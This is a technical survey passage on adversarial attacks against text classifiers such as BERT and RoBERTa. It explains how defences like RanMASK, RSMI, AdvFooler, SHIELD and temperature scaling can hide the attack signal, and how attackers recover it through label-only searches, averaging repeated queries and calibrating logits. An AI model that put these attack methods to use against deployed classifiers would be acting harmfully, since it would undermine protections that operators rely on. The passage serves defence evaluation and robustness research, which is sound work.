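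For a 43-word report with 90% masking and five changed words, Δ, the share of copies that show at least one changed word, is 0.40, so the certificate requires at least 84% of the copies to vote correctly. At this masking rate, Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the AG News texts against five changed words, with 91.1% clean accuracy. The version with 5% masking scores far higher with voting under TextFooler but has almost no guarantee, because a single changed word appears in 95% of the copies and even a unanimous vote cannot meet the certificate's condition.

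Substituting p for β is somewhat optimistic, because the test averaged over randomly chosen positions, while an attacker can choose the words that matter most. Setting β to 1 is always safe and would raise the required share of correct votes from 84% to 90%. Even the published certificate covers far fewer word changes than the benchmark allows TextFooler, which may change up to 30% of the words, or about 13 in an average news report. The certificate supports the claim that heavy masking gives some real protection, but it can't confirm the 47.9%.

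The objection is weakest when the copies have similar logits. Voting hides the signal in these cases, but the vote and the average usually produce the same label. In the film example, the text that defeats the average also defeats the vote. A greedy attack stops as soon as the average crosses zero, when the copies may still disagree, so some of the texts it finds would fail against the vote. Researchers could count these failures by testing the texts that fooled the averaged version on the voting version, but neither paper reports doing this.

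### Attacks that read only the label

A decision-based attack is a more direct test because it doesn't use the scores. Most attacks of this kind start from a text that already has the wrong label and work back towards the original. Suppose random swaps against the voting classifier above first produce "a really grand movie", which gets a negative label. The attack then restores the original words one at a time, keeping each restoration that leaves the label negative. It can restore "film", but restoring "great" or "truly" turns the label positive, so those two swaps stay. The result is "a really grand film", the example that TextFooler missed, found without needing a partial drop in score.

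Because the copies are random, the vote on a text near the decision boundary can change from one query to the next. If each copy has a 52% chance of a negative vote, a fresh set of 100 copies will give a positive majority about three times in ten. The attack may therefore stop at a text that fooled the classifier only once. Repeating a query and taking the most common answer would reduce this problem, but the attacker would need more queries. Drawing more copies also makes the vote more consistent, and *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* found that plain random masking became easier to attack as the number of copies grew.

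Hoang and colleagues tested a label-only attack on a related defence that adds random noise inside the network but takes no vote. Undefended BERT kept 58.3% accuracy, while the defended versions kept 78.8% to 85.7%, with higher accuracy at higher noise levels. To exclude successes due to chance, they classified each supposed adversarial example five times and counted the most frequent label. The attack itself did not repeat its queries, so a misleading label could still misdirect its search. It was also fairly weak, since TextFooler reduced undefended BERT to 36.8% on AG News and 11.9% on IMDb in the same paper. The result suggests that randomness can obstruct label-only searches too, but it doesn't show how SAFER or RanMASK would perform against a stronger one.

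Li and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the literature had no effective way to attack voting ensembles. Label-only attacks have improved since then, mainly by finding adversarial examples with fewer queries. The attack in *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text instead of a heavily altered one. It blanks out words at random and records how often the label stays the same, to find a small set of words that usually preserves the label when kept. In the film-review phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" preserved the label more often than keeping any other single word, and keeping "great" and "character" together preserved it often enough to meet the attack's threshold. The attack then replaces those words with synonyms. *PivotAttack* reports a better balance of success rate and words changed than seven earlier label-only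 attacks, with a limit of 100 queries per text.

This method could matter for voting defences because it derives a graded measure of importance from labels alone. A vote that stays unanimous after one deletion may change after several. The signal could be weaker against RanMASK, though, because its underlying classifier was trained on texts with many missing words.

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the heavily altered starting point but drops the greedy search. The attack repeatedly proposes a new synonym at one of the changed positions, and it can return to a word it has already changed. It accepts or rejects each proposal by a random rule that favours fluent texts close to the original and positions where earlier changes flipped the label. The paper reports better results than earlier label-only attacks on six models, including BERT and GPT-4o.

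No one seems to have published results for a strong label-only attack on SAFER or RanMASK, even though such attacks are well suited to voting defences. The main experiments in *PivotAttack* cover ordinary classifiers and language models, and *LimeAttack* (2023) tested its label-only method on two defences that rely on adversarial training. *SEP-Attack* (2026) reports a 97.9% success rate on IMDb against a different defence, SHIELD, using texts prepared on other models.

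Work on images has gone further. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) combined several networks that each already had some resistance to attack, and designed new white-box attacks specifically for the vote. The ensemble kept 59.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than any single member. That figure doesn't apply to SAFER and RanMASK, which take votes from one network on many altered inputs, but they can be tested in the same way. An attacker who has the network's weights can draw the random copies, choose each swap by how much it lowers their average logit, and continue until the vote changes.

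## Random masking and noise at prediction time

Randomness at prediction time can hide the signal an attack needs by making the score vary so much that the attack can't identify which changes helped, whereas majority voting hides it by keeping the score flat. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, by Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), proposes a defence called RSMI that relies on such randomness. The paper also includes an experiment in which a simpler method, plain random masking, hid the signal in this way.

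### How RSMI reaches a label

RSMI, a defence by Moon and colleagues, adds random noise to the output of three or four hidden layers each time the network runs. To find the words that most influence the prediction, it computes the gradient of the loss at each word's embedding and ranks the words by gradient size. It uses the predicted label to compute the loss because the correct one is unknown. It then replaces the top two to four words with BERT's mask token. An attacker's substitutions will probably rank high, so masking may remove some of them. Moon and colleagues also train the network with the noise and the masks.

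The noise can change the prediction from one run to the next, so RSMI predicts in two steps:

1. It masks the top-ranked words, runs the network five times and takes a majority vote. If a statistical test finds the vote decisive, RSMI returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it makes 50 copies of the text, each with masks placed at random among the high-ranking words, and takes a vote over those.

With five runs and the published threshold, only a unanimous first vote seems to pass the test.

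In their attack tests, Moon and colleagues averaged the logits of the 50 copies to avoid the flat scores that voting produces. They describe this change only for the second step and don't specify what score the attack receives when the first five runs agree. If that score is a share of votes, it would still be flat for the clearest texts.

The table gives accuracy under TextFooler. The middle column keeps the noise but drops the masks at prediction time.

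| Texts and model | Undefended | RSMI without masks | Full RSMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews, BERT | 5.9% | 34.9% | 56.4% |
| IMDb reviews, RoBERTa | 0.5% | 47.0% | 73.4% |
| AG News, BERT | 16.8% | 60.4% | 63.2% |
| AG News, RoBERTa | 23.9% | 66.4% | 74.1% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than two points in each case. Hoang and colleagues later tested RSMI under their own settings and measured 51.4% accuracy under attack on IMDb, compared with 11.9% for undefended BERT. The gain against ordinary TextFooler therefore held in an independent test, but that attack does not account for the defence's randomness.

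### One masked copy or fifty

Moon and colleagues also tested masking without the noise or the two-step prediction, comparing their gradient-guided masks with random ones. The random version can average its predictions over any number of copies, k. The table gives the attack's success rate, so lower is better for the defender.

| Masked words | Random, k = 1 | Random, k = 5 | Random, k = 10 | Random, k = 50 | Gradient-guided |
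|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.65% | 97.95% | 99.68% | 100% | 96.55% |
| 2 | 76.57% | 90.84% | 93.11% | 96.27% | 83.12% |
| 3 | 70.05% | 86.34% | 90.08% | 92.76% | 90.81% |
| 4 | 65.34% | 78.86% | 79.74% | 82.64% | 81.34% |
| 5 | 68.35% | 86.31% | 90.70% | 96.26% | 80.72% |

Random masking appears most robust when the classifier uses a single masked copy of the text, and less robust each time it averages over more copies. Moon and colleagues conclude that this apparent robustness comes largely from attack obfuscation.

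The reason is that averaging over more copies makes the classifier's answers to a text more consistent without changing their average. With one copy, the score depends partly on which words the mask covers. When TextFooler compares "grand" with "fine" as replacements for "great", the better choice can look worse because the mask fell on "truly" in one query and on "film" in the other. Averaging over 50 copies cuts this random variation to about a seventh, so the attack can again identify which replacement does more damage. Steadier answers would not have helped the attack this much if masking had removed the classifier's errors.

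Chance also helps the attacker when k is 1, because a random mask can flip the label of a text that the classifier usually gets right. That would raise the success rate in the first column, so it can't explain why the rate is lowest there. In other settings, chance is the dominant effect. Hoang and colleagues applied RanMASK's random masks to an ordinary BERT that had not been trained on masked text, and used one masked copy per query. Accuracy under attack on AG News fell to 0%, presumably because the masks changed the label so often that an attack sending hundreds of queries was bound to succeed.

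Gradient-guided masking is deterministic in this experiment. The same text always gets the same masks and the same score, so random variation doesn't affect the attack success rates, which range from 80.72% to 96.55%. These rates are higher than those for random masking in every row when one copy is used (k = 1), but lower in every row when 50 are used (k = 50). A researcher who tested only single copies would therefore have picked the wrong method. The advantage over 50 random copies ranges from 1.3 to 15.5 points and doesn't grow steadily with the number of masks.

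### Applying the test to RSMI itself

The full method restores the randomness. Moon and colleagues report that RSMI kept 64% accuracy under TextFooler with five copies and no second step, and 74.1% with two-step prediction. They credit the improvement to the mixture of noise and random masks, which makes it harder for an attack to estimate the best direction for its changes. They called much the same mechanism obfuscation when discussing random masking.

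At least some of those ten points may instead reflect a real improvement, because the second step could reduce the number of labels that flip by chance. It replaces five runs with 50 on texts where the five disagree, and these are the texts whose labels are most likely to flip this way. An attack that averaged its scores over repeated queries could help separate the two effects, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices include one.

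In an appendix, Moon and colleagues took the adversarial examples that had fooled RSMI and classified them again in 1,000 independent runs. In each run, RSMI labelled most of them correctly. Many of the attack's successes therefore depended on chance in a single query, and the measured accuracy would have been higher if the defender had reclassified each text. But an attacker who knew about the randomness would keep searching until the text fooled the classifier consistently.

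Most of RSMI's gain seems to depend on the noise and the two-step prediction. With gradient-guided masks alone, the attack still succeeded at least 80.72% of the time, whereas full RSMI cut TextFooler's success rate on IMDb to 38.83% with BERT and 21.08% with RoBERTa. The comparison is rough because Moon and colleagues don't name the dataset for the masking experiment.

The gain may still be real. Training with noise can teach a network to ignore small changes, and averaging the logits of 50 copies already gives the attack fairly steady scores for borderline texts. Moon and colleagues also found that the internal representations of an adversarial example and its original stayed closer together in RSMI than in an ordinary network, especially at the layers with added noise. This supports a real smoothing effect, although the evidence would be weaker if most of the adversarial examples had succeeded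 by chance.

### A guarantee measured in distance

RSMI also comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let p_a and p_b be the probabilities of the two likeliest labels after averaging over the noise, σ_l the standard deviation of the noise at layer l, and Φ⁻¹ the function that converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The theorem states that the label stays the same for any altered input x′ with

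‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ (1 / 2σ₁) × (1 + σ₂²) × … × (1 + σ_L²) × [Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)]

The left side is the L2 distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance, between the embeddings of the original and altered texts.

The formula conflicts with the standard result for noise at a single layer, which the paper also quotes. In the standard result, the radius is σ/2 times the final bracket, so it grows with the noise. Applied to one layer, the new formula gives 1/(2σ) times the bracket, so the radius shrinks as the noise increases. With σ = 0.3 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the standard radius is 0.38 and the new one is 4.27. The error seems to be an inverted σ in the step of the proof that rescales the noise.

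Even a correct radius would offer little assurance against synonym attacks, because a single word swap may move a text far outside it. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that an altered text is not guaranteed to lie within the radius, and they describe their evidence for RSMI's effectiveness as empirical.

### What it costs to average out the noise

The averaging that Athalye and colleagues used against randomised image defences is called expectation over transformation. If the defence applies a random change t to the input x, the attacker targets the average output over all possible changes. The technique relies on the identity

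∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

TextFooler can average scores instead of gradients, by sending each candidate text several times.

Suppose random noise makes a classifier's logit gap vary with a standard deviation of 2. The gap averages 1.0 for "a truly fine film" and 0.6 for "a truly grand film", so "grand" is the better replacement by 0.4. If the attack sends each text n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2 × √(2/n). With one query per text, the standard error is 2.83, and the attack picks "grand" only about 56% of the time. With 200 queries per text, the standard error falls to 0.2, half the true difference, and the attack picks "grand" about 98% of the time.

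At that rate, TextFooler might need 21,000 queries instead of 105 for this short review, and the average for an IMDb review rises from 1,134 to about 227,000. Larger effects need fewer repeats, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. Six are enough to detect the drop of 2.4 from "great" to "grand". An attacker could try every candidate a few times and spend the remaining queries on the closest contenders. Someone with a copy of the network pays only for computing time, and can sometimes switch the noise off.

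### AdvFooler

Hoang and colleagues designed AdvFooler, the defence they tested with a label-only attack (see the previous section), specifically to mislead attacks that work by sending queries. It adds noise to the hidden layers of an existing classifier, without retraining it. The defender raises the noise until clean accuracy has dropped by about one point. In one news report, the noise made "Yesterday" look like the most important word instead of "Airlines", so an attack would have started with the wrong word.

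Hoang and colleagues prove that, for small noise, the measured importance of a word follows a normal distribution centred on its importance in the undefended classifier. As they point out, an attacker who repeats the measurement therefore recovers the original ranking. They leave this attack to future work in their discussion of limitations, but in an appendix they test versions of TextFooler and TextBugger that average over the noise. The table shows accuracy under attack with BERT.

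| Texts and attack | Undefended | AdvFooler, ordinary attack | AdvFooler, averaging, same query limit | AdvFooler, averaging, ten times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 36.8% | 50.1% | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| AG News, TextBugger | 35.2% | 50.1% | 72.2% | 40.5% |
| IMDb, TextFooler | 11.9% | 49.1% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| IMDb, TextBugger | 9.2% | 42.4% | 59.5% | 38.6% |

The 49.1% comes from the main results. The appendix gives 40.7%, which looks like a copying error, since that is the figure for BERT-Attack in the main results.

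With the same query limit, averaging made the attack much weaker because the attack ran out of queries before finishing. With ten times the limit, about two-thirds of AdvFooler's gain on AG News was lost. On IMDb, 79% of the gain remained against TextFooler and 89% against TextBugger. Hoang and colleagues conclude that averaging has limited practical value against their defence. That is reasonable where a service charges for or restricts queries, but the AG News results suggest that most of the errors were still there. The IMDb results are harder to interpret without knowing how many times the attack repeated each query, because the remaining gain could be real or the scores could still have been too noisy.

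In another appendix, Hoang and colleagues tested AdvFooler against HotFlip, a gradient-based attack, with and without noise in the network that HotFlip used. They ran each adversarial example through AdvFooler five times and took the most common label. When HotFlip used the noisy network, AdvFooler kept 60.8% accuracy on AG News, compared with 37.7% for undefended BERT. When HotFlip used the original network without noise, AdvFooler kept 48.3%. On IMDb, the same change lowered AdvFooler's accuracy from 84.4% to 77.3%, compared with 59.3% for undefended BERT. The attack worked better when it ignored the defence, which suggests that the noise was masking the gradients. Some of AdvFooler's remaining advantage may arise because HotFlip stops as soon as a text crosses the decision boundary, where a little noise can push it back. An attacker could instead keep changing the text until it is further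 past the boundary.

### SHIELD

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, also set out to confuse the search, but their defence relies only partly on randomness. It replaces the last layer of a trained network with five small prediction heads, each trained to rely on different features of the text. The combined output is

ŷ = (1/5) × Σ αⱼ wⱼ ŷⱼ

where ŷⱼ is the output of head j, wⱼ is a weight that depends on the text, and αⱼ is a further weight that also depends on random noise. When an attacker changes a word, the mix of heads can change too. Le and colleagues compare this to attacking a model that keeps changing.

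They tested 14 attacks on four kinds of network and three datasets. Accuracy under attack was no worse in 154 of the 168 combinations. For RoBERTa on film reviews, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 5% to 39%. They had chosen the temperature that controls the random weights by its performance against TextFooler and DeepWordBug. As with RanMASK's masking rate, such tuning can favour settings that obstruct attacks.

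Le and colleagues argue that an attacker would learn nothing new by repeating a query, because the same text always goes to the same expert heads and the noise preserves their ranking. If so, the classifier is close to a fixed function of its input and misclassifies the same texts each time, even if they are hard to find by changing one word at a time. If the noise does change the scores appreciably, an attacker could reduce it by averaging over repeated queries. They tested no attack that averages, so it isn't clear which description fits better. Random weighting alone did little in some cases. For a recurrent network on film reviews, accuracy under TextFooler was 2% with random weighting alone and 18% with the complete method.

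A broader search is a better test of the input-dependent part. The PSO attack keeps a population of candidate texts rather than committing to one change at a time. On film reviews, SHIELD raised RoBERTa's accuracy under PSO only from 7% to 15%, and BERT's fell from 14% to 12%. That fits the idea that SHIELD mainly hinders greedy searches, but under IGA, another population-based attack, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 13% to 50%. The high success rate of *SEP-Attack* against SHIELD, mentioned earlier, is stronger evidence that errors remain, because the attack worked from other models and so avoided SHIELD's confusing feedback.

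### Random rewriting

Averaging has weakened some text defences less than it weakened the image defences. In *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) tried several ways to rewrite a text before classifying it, including substituting random synonyms and translating it into another language and back. They tested each method on finished adversarial examples, then during the attack, when every query was rewritten. The figures are for BERT attacked with TextFooler on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences.

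| Rewriting | Accuracy on finished examples | Accuracy when the attack queries the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Random synonyms | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| Translation and back | 76.6% | 36.0% |

Translation repaired the largest number of finished adversarial examples, but gave no protection when the attack ran its search with translation in place. Random synonyms repaired fewer, so much of their higher score during the attack probably comes from disrupting the search. Wang and colleagues recognise both effects.

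They then adapted TextFooler and BERT-Attack to average the scores of several randomly rewritten versions of each candidate. Across four datasets, accuracy under attack fell by 1.9 to 7.4 points. On IMDb, it fell from 89.2% to 87.3% under TextFooler, compared with an accuracy of 12.4% for the undefended model. Wang and colleagues suggest that averaging works better on images because image attacks follow gradients, while text attacks try a limited number of word combinations, few of which may fool the classifier under most rewritings.

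The lack of gradients is not a convincing explanation on its own, because averaging also steadies the scores that rank words. A shortage of stable adversarial examples would be a strength of the defence, and the 59.6% accuracy on finished examples suggests that random synonyms do repair some errors. But the starting accuracies in this experiment match those of the complete defence, which rewrites only the texts that a detector flags as suspicious. The adapted attacks average over the rewriting but do not try to evade the detector, so the detector may be as responsible for the small drop in accuracy as the random synonyms are.

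## Training that makes a classifier overconfident

Voting and random noise obstruct attacks at prediction time, but training can also make a classifier's scores useless to an attacker. Raina and colleagues found that some training methods make text classifiers so confident that the predicted label scores close to 1 for nearly every text. Measured accuracy under attack can then triple, although the classifier is about as easy to fool as before.

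### Confidence and temperature

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the texts it labels with a confidence of 0.8, for example, it should get 80% right. For a predicted label ĉ, a correct label c and any confidence level p, perfect calibration means

P(ĉ = c | confidence = p) = p

Most neural networks are somewhat overconfident. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of about 10,700 positive and negative sentences from film reviews. Its average confidence on test sentences was 97.1%, but its accuracy was 89.0%. This much overconfidence doesn't hinder an attack, since correcting it only changed the model's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 17.82% to 17.80%.

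To create more extreme cases, the researchers divided the finished network's logits by a temperature T, as in defensive distillation but without any retraining. With two categories, the formula is

probability of "positive" = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T))

Very low temperatures push the confidence in the predicted label towards 1, and very high ones push it towards 1/C, where C is the number of categories. In both cases, the confidence varies very little from one text to another, so scores and gradients provide little information that an attack can use.

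The film review from the earlier sections shows what happens at a temperature of 0.01.

| Text sent to the classifier | Logit gap | Gap ÷ 0.01 | Stored probability of "positive" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a truly great film | 3.0 | 300 | 1 | positive |
| a truly film (deletion, for ranking only) | 1.0 | 100 | 1 | positive |
| a truly grand film | 0.6 | 60 | 1 | positive |
| a really grand film | −0.2 | −20 | 0.000000002 | negative |

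The first three probabilities are slightly below 1, but they round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic once the divided gap exceeds about 17, and in 64-bit arithmetic above about 37. TextFooler therefore gets stuck, as it did with rounded scores and unanimous votes, although the two-word change still flips the label.

### The same classifier with different scores

Raina and colleagues ran four attacks on DeBERTa at its normal temperature and at a very low one. The low temperature left every clean prediction unchanged, but it raised accuracy from 17.82% to 54.35% under TextFooler, from 20.42% to 59.29% under PWWS, and from 20.11% to 65.60% under DeepWordBug.

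Accuracy under the BAE attack rose much less, from 31.39% to 37.71%. An attack can still succeed without useful scores if a single word swap flips the label, and BAE may find more of these swaps because its replacements can include words with the opposite meaning.

The effect also appeared with BERT and RoBERTa, and on two other datasets. On a set of tweets sorted into six emotions, the low temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.77% to 16.62%. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.63% to 84.79%, nine points below clean accuracy.

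### Overconfidence by accident

The researchers came across the problem while adapting an image method called Danskin's Descent Direction to text. Adversarial training usually updates the network's weights using one harmful perturbation of each input. An update that lowers the loss on that perturbation may raise it on another. The adapted method, DDi-AT, finds several perturbations of the word embeddings and combines their gradients:

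update direction = −Gα / ‖Gα‖

The columns of G are the gradients for the different perturbations. The weights α are non-negative, add up to 1 and make the combined gradient Gα as short as possible. Dividing by ‖Gα‖, the length of the combined gradient, is called gradient normalisation.

DDi-AT produced an average confidence of 99.97% on clean sentences. When Raina and colleagues removed the normalisation, average confidence fell to 96.98%. When they replaced it with gradient clipping, which shortens only gradients above a set length, average confidence was 97.16%. Adding normalisation to ordinary training raised average confidence from 97.08% to 99.96%.

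These experiments identify the cause but don't show how it makes the classifier overconfident. Gradients normally shrink as a network learns its training texts, so texts it already labels confidently have less influence. Normalisation gives every batch a gradient of the same length, so the network keeps learning from texts it already gets right. It can lower the loss on those texts by enlarging its logits, which is probably why it becomes overconfident.

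The table shows accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes before and after the researchers corrected the confidence for the attack. PGD is a form of adversarial training that perturbs word embeddings.

| Training and temperature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under TextFooler after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.96% | 17.82% | 17.80% |
| Ordinary training, very low temperature | 88.96% | 54.35% | 17.82% |
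| Ordinary training with normalisation | 88.56% | 47.22% | 18.79% |
| DDi-AT | 87.90% | 56.54% | 18.36% |
| PGD with normalisation | 88.59% | 58.02% | 17.73% |
| PGD without normalisation | 88.24% | 19.92% | 19.90% |
| Training on DeepWordBug examples | 87.12% | 22.36% | 22.36% |

Without calibration, DDi-AT seems to gain 38.7 points over ordinary training, but with calibration it gains only half a point. PGD with normalisation loses its entire gain. The small gains in the last two rows remain, which suggests that calibration doesn't simply make every classifier easier to attack.

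Calibration can also change which version of a method looks best. Raina and colleagues varied the number of steps that DDi-AT uses to find each perturbation. With three steps, accuracy under the PWWS attack was 61.07% before calibration and 23.08% after. With seven steps, it was 40.06% before and 31.21% after, compared with 20.42% for ordinary training. A designer who looked only at accuracy before calibration would have chosen three steps, although seven gave the larger real gain.

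### Two ways to recover the signal

The simpler remedy is to calibrate the classifier on clean texts:

1. Collect the classifier's logits for a set of correctly labelled texts.
2. Find the temperature that gives the correct labels the highest probability overall, by minimising the sum of −log P(correct label).
3. Divide the logits by that temperature and attack the rescaled classifier.
4. Send the resulting adversarial examples to the original classifier.

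The last step works because rescaling never changes which logit is largest, so both versions give every text the same label. In the film review example, a temperature of 100 would turn the gaps of 300 and 60 back into 3.0 and 0.6. TextFooler would then find "a really grand film" as easily as it did originally.

The other remedy is to search directly for the temperature at which accuracy under attack is lowest. Raina and colleagues observed that this accuracy is high at both extremes of confidence and falls to a single low point in between. They attack the validation texts at temperatures of 1 and 10 to determine whether to look higher or lower, then narrow the range in up to ten rounds. They ran the search with DeepWordBug and applied the resulting temperature to all four attacks.

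Both remedies need labelled texts and access to the logits. If a service returns only probabilities, an attacker can recover the gap between a two-category classifier's logits as ln(p₊/p₋), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of "positive" and "negative", unless the service has rounded either one to zero. Calibration is harder to detect than the direct search because it uses only ordinary texts, which a service has no reason to block, but the attack that follows it still sends many near-identical texts, as the search does. A researcher testing a local model can use either method, so the two differ mainly in computing time.

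Other kinds of calibration worked less well. Platt scaling, which adjusts the scores more flexibly, left the overconfident model with an average accuracy of 34.55% under TextFooler, and the result varied widely between runs. Raina and colleagues recommend that every robustness evaluation include at least temperature calibration.

#### Classifiers with too little confidence

Calibration on clean texts failed when the researchers used a very high temperature. The classifier's average confidence was 50.00007% before calibration and 50.00004% after, and its accuracy under TextFooler went from 20.98% to 21.89%. The direct search lowered accuracy to 17.82%, the same as for ordinary training.

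Raina and colleagues suggest that the correct temperature is harder to find in this case because it must lie between 0 and 1, whereas an overconfident model allows any value above 1. The shape of the loss probably matters too. At 50.00007% confidence, halving the temperature would lower the average loss by only about 0.000001, which gives a method that follows the slope very little guidance, even though the model needs a temperature of roughly one-millionth. The direct search doesn't depend on this slope, because it measures how well the attack performs at each temperature.

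#### Adversarial examples from another model

An attacker might try to avoid the problem by finding adversarial examples on an ordinary model and sending them to the overconfident one. Raina and colleagues tried this against DDi-AT.

| Attack | Direct attack on DDi-AT | Examples from the ordinary model | Direct attack after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.54% | 52.47% | 18.36% |
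| PWWS | 61.07% | 50.00% | 23.08% |
| DeepWordBug | 66.73% | 48.53% | 22.89% |
| BAE | 39.18% | 48.91% | 31.80% |

For the first three attacks, the borrowed examples produced between 11% and 42% of the drop that calibration produced. For BAE, they worked worse than the direct attack. The borrowed examples were probably less effective because an attack stops as soon as a text crosses the first model's decision boundary, and another model's boundary lies in a slightly different place. Transferred examples can therefore expose hidden errors, but their failure is weak evidence that a defence works.

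### Rounding and the weighting of scores

With two categories, a larger logit gap gives a higher probability at any temperature. With exact arithmetic, temperature would therefore never change which deletion or synonym lowers the score most. TextFooler uses scores only to rank words and candidates. It gives extra importance to deletions that flip the label, but those already lower the score most. A low temperature should therefore not affect its search on Rotten Tomatoes if the arithmetic is exact.

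In an appendix, Raina and colleagues compared how TextFooler ranked each sentence's words on the ordinary and overconfident versions of the same classifier. The average rank correlation was 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The rankings most likely differ because of rounding, since words whose effects all round to zero end up in an arbitrary order.

PWWS also depends on the size of the scores. It applies softmax to the fall in probability from blanking each word, then multiplies the result by the fall from the word's best substitute. If all the falls from blanking become tiny, softmax gives every word nearly the same weight, which can change the final order even without rounding. The appendix reports a correlation of 0.28 for PWWS, but that figure compares only the effects of blanking words, before this weighting.

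The appendix therefore doesn't measure how much each cause contributes to the apparent gain in accuracy. The paper doesn't give the value of the low temperature either, so readers can't calculate how many scores rounded to 1. In the main results, the low temperature raised accuracy by 36.5 points under TextFooler, which uses only the order of the scores, and by 38.9 points under PWWS, which also uses their size. These similar gains suggest that rounding alone could produce most of the effect, but the comparison is rough because the two attacks also use different synonyms.

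With three or more categories, temperature can change how an attack ranks replacements, even in exact arithmetic. Suppose one replacement gives logits of 5, 3 and 3, and another gives 5, 3.4 and 0, with the correct category first. At a temperature of 1, the correct category has a probability of 0.787 after the first replacement and 0.827 after the second, so the attack chooses the first. At 0.5, the probabilities are 0.965 and 0.961, so it chooses the second. Lowering the temperature gives the strongest rival category more weight relative to the others.

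This may partly explain why a very high temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler by 27.5 points on AG News, which has four categories, but by only 3.2 on Rotten Tomatoes. Rounding could also contribute, because at an average confidence of 50.00007%, the probabilities of typical Rotten Tomatoes sentences lie only about a dozen 32-bit floating-point steps above one-half.

### A gain from training at a high temperature

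Raina and colleagues also trained with a high temperature and returned it to 1 for prediction. This resembles defensive distillation without the soft labels or the second network. They combined it with gradient normalisation, which limited the loss of clean accuracy. The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy under attack on Rotten Tomatoes, with training temperatures of 1 and 200.

| Attack | Trained at 1, calibrated | Trained at 200, not calibrated | Trained at 200, calibrated |
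|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 18.79% | 56.62% | 26.83% |
| PWWS | 21.36% | 61.01% | 31.49% |
| DeepWordBug | 21.11% | 67.20% | 35.18% |
| BAE | 32.40% | 38.87% | 35.83% |

Calibration removes almost four-fifths of the apparent gain under TextFooler. The other 8.0 points remain after the check that exposed DDi-AT, and they come with a one-point loss in clean accuracy.

Raina and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from larger gaps between the logits, because an attack then has to change the logits more. Defensive distillation also produced larger gaps. This cannot be the whole explanation, because dividing the logits by a very low temperature also widens the gaps but doesn't protect any text. Training must also have changed which texts the classifier gets wrong. A high temperature keeps the probabilities close together for longer, so texts the network already gets right continue to influence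 its weights, but nobody has shown that this causes the gain. The researchers leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

A high training temperature also helped when combined with existing forms of adversarial training. Calibrated accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.73% to 24.55% with PGD and from 19.51% to 25.17% with FreeLB, another method that perturbs embeddings. The 19.51% for FreeLB is identical to the result without gradient normalisation, so the paper may have reused it. This probably matters little, because normalisation barely changed the calibrated accuracy of the model trained at a temperature of 200.

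The benefit was less consistent on other datasets. On pairs of sentences that may be paraphrases, a training temperature of 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 38.83% to 43.92%, but a temperature of 50 lowered it to 31.88%. On the emotion tweets, a temperature of 200 raised accuracy under attack from 6.53% to 11.82% but reduced clean accuracy by seven points. On the full AG News training set, a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.46% to 23.50%. With only 10,000 training texts, the same temperature raised it from 32.33% to 38.33%, a difference the researchers could not explain.

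*Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) makes a similar claim for images, reporting that training at high temperatures gives "enormous robustness" to gradient-based attacks. Defensive distillation also stopped such attacks at first, so this result needs the same check with rescaled logits.

### A benchmark that puts temperature first

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) compared seven published defences, including training at a temperature of 10. The main experiments used TextFooler and TextBugger, in their default TextAttack settings, to attack three networks on four classification datasets. Training at high temperature gave the highest accuracy under attack in 23 of the 24 comparisons. It added no more than 10% to the training time in the cases measured, while PGD took four to ten times as long as ordinary training.

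Wang and Lin don't describe calibrating any defence at test time. They cite the warning from Raina and colleagues but credit the high accuracy to the method's ability to correct overconfidence. Raina and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, since their model trained at 200 showed a large false gain until they calibrated it.

Both papers tested a training temperature of 10 on the same film review collection, which allows a rough comparison of accuracy under TextFooler.

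| Network | Raina and colleagues, calibrated | Gain | Wang and Lin, no calibration described | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 21.01% → 25.88% | 4.87 points | 3.94% → 35.27% | 31.33 points |
| RoBERTa | 17.01% → 21.96% | 4.95 points | 6.75% → 42.40% | 35.65 points |
| DeBERTa | 18.79% → 23.23% | 4.44 points | 9.94% → 47.84% | 37.90 points |

The calibrated gains are 12 to 16% as large. Calibration may not account for the whole difference, because the undefended models also differ by 9 to 17 points. The papers used different training settings and versions of DeBERTa. Still, Wang and Lin's gains look much more like Raina and colleagues' uncalibrated gains than their calibrated ones.

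The method might still rank first after calibration, but with a much smaller lead. The number of queries is inconclusive. On film reviews with DeBERTa, TextFooler's average query count rose from 101 to 180. Wang and Lin interpret this as a sign that the model is harder to attack, but flat scores would also raise the count.

The advantage almost disappeared on two multiple-choice tests of common sense, where training-time temperature raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler by only 1.2 and 0.9 points. These results are hard to compare with those for film reviews because the models scored each answer separately and the attack used about 12 to 16 queries per question.

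Wang and Lin also propose a variant, TTSO++, that adjusts the temperature for each training text:

T = 10 + 0.5 × H(p)

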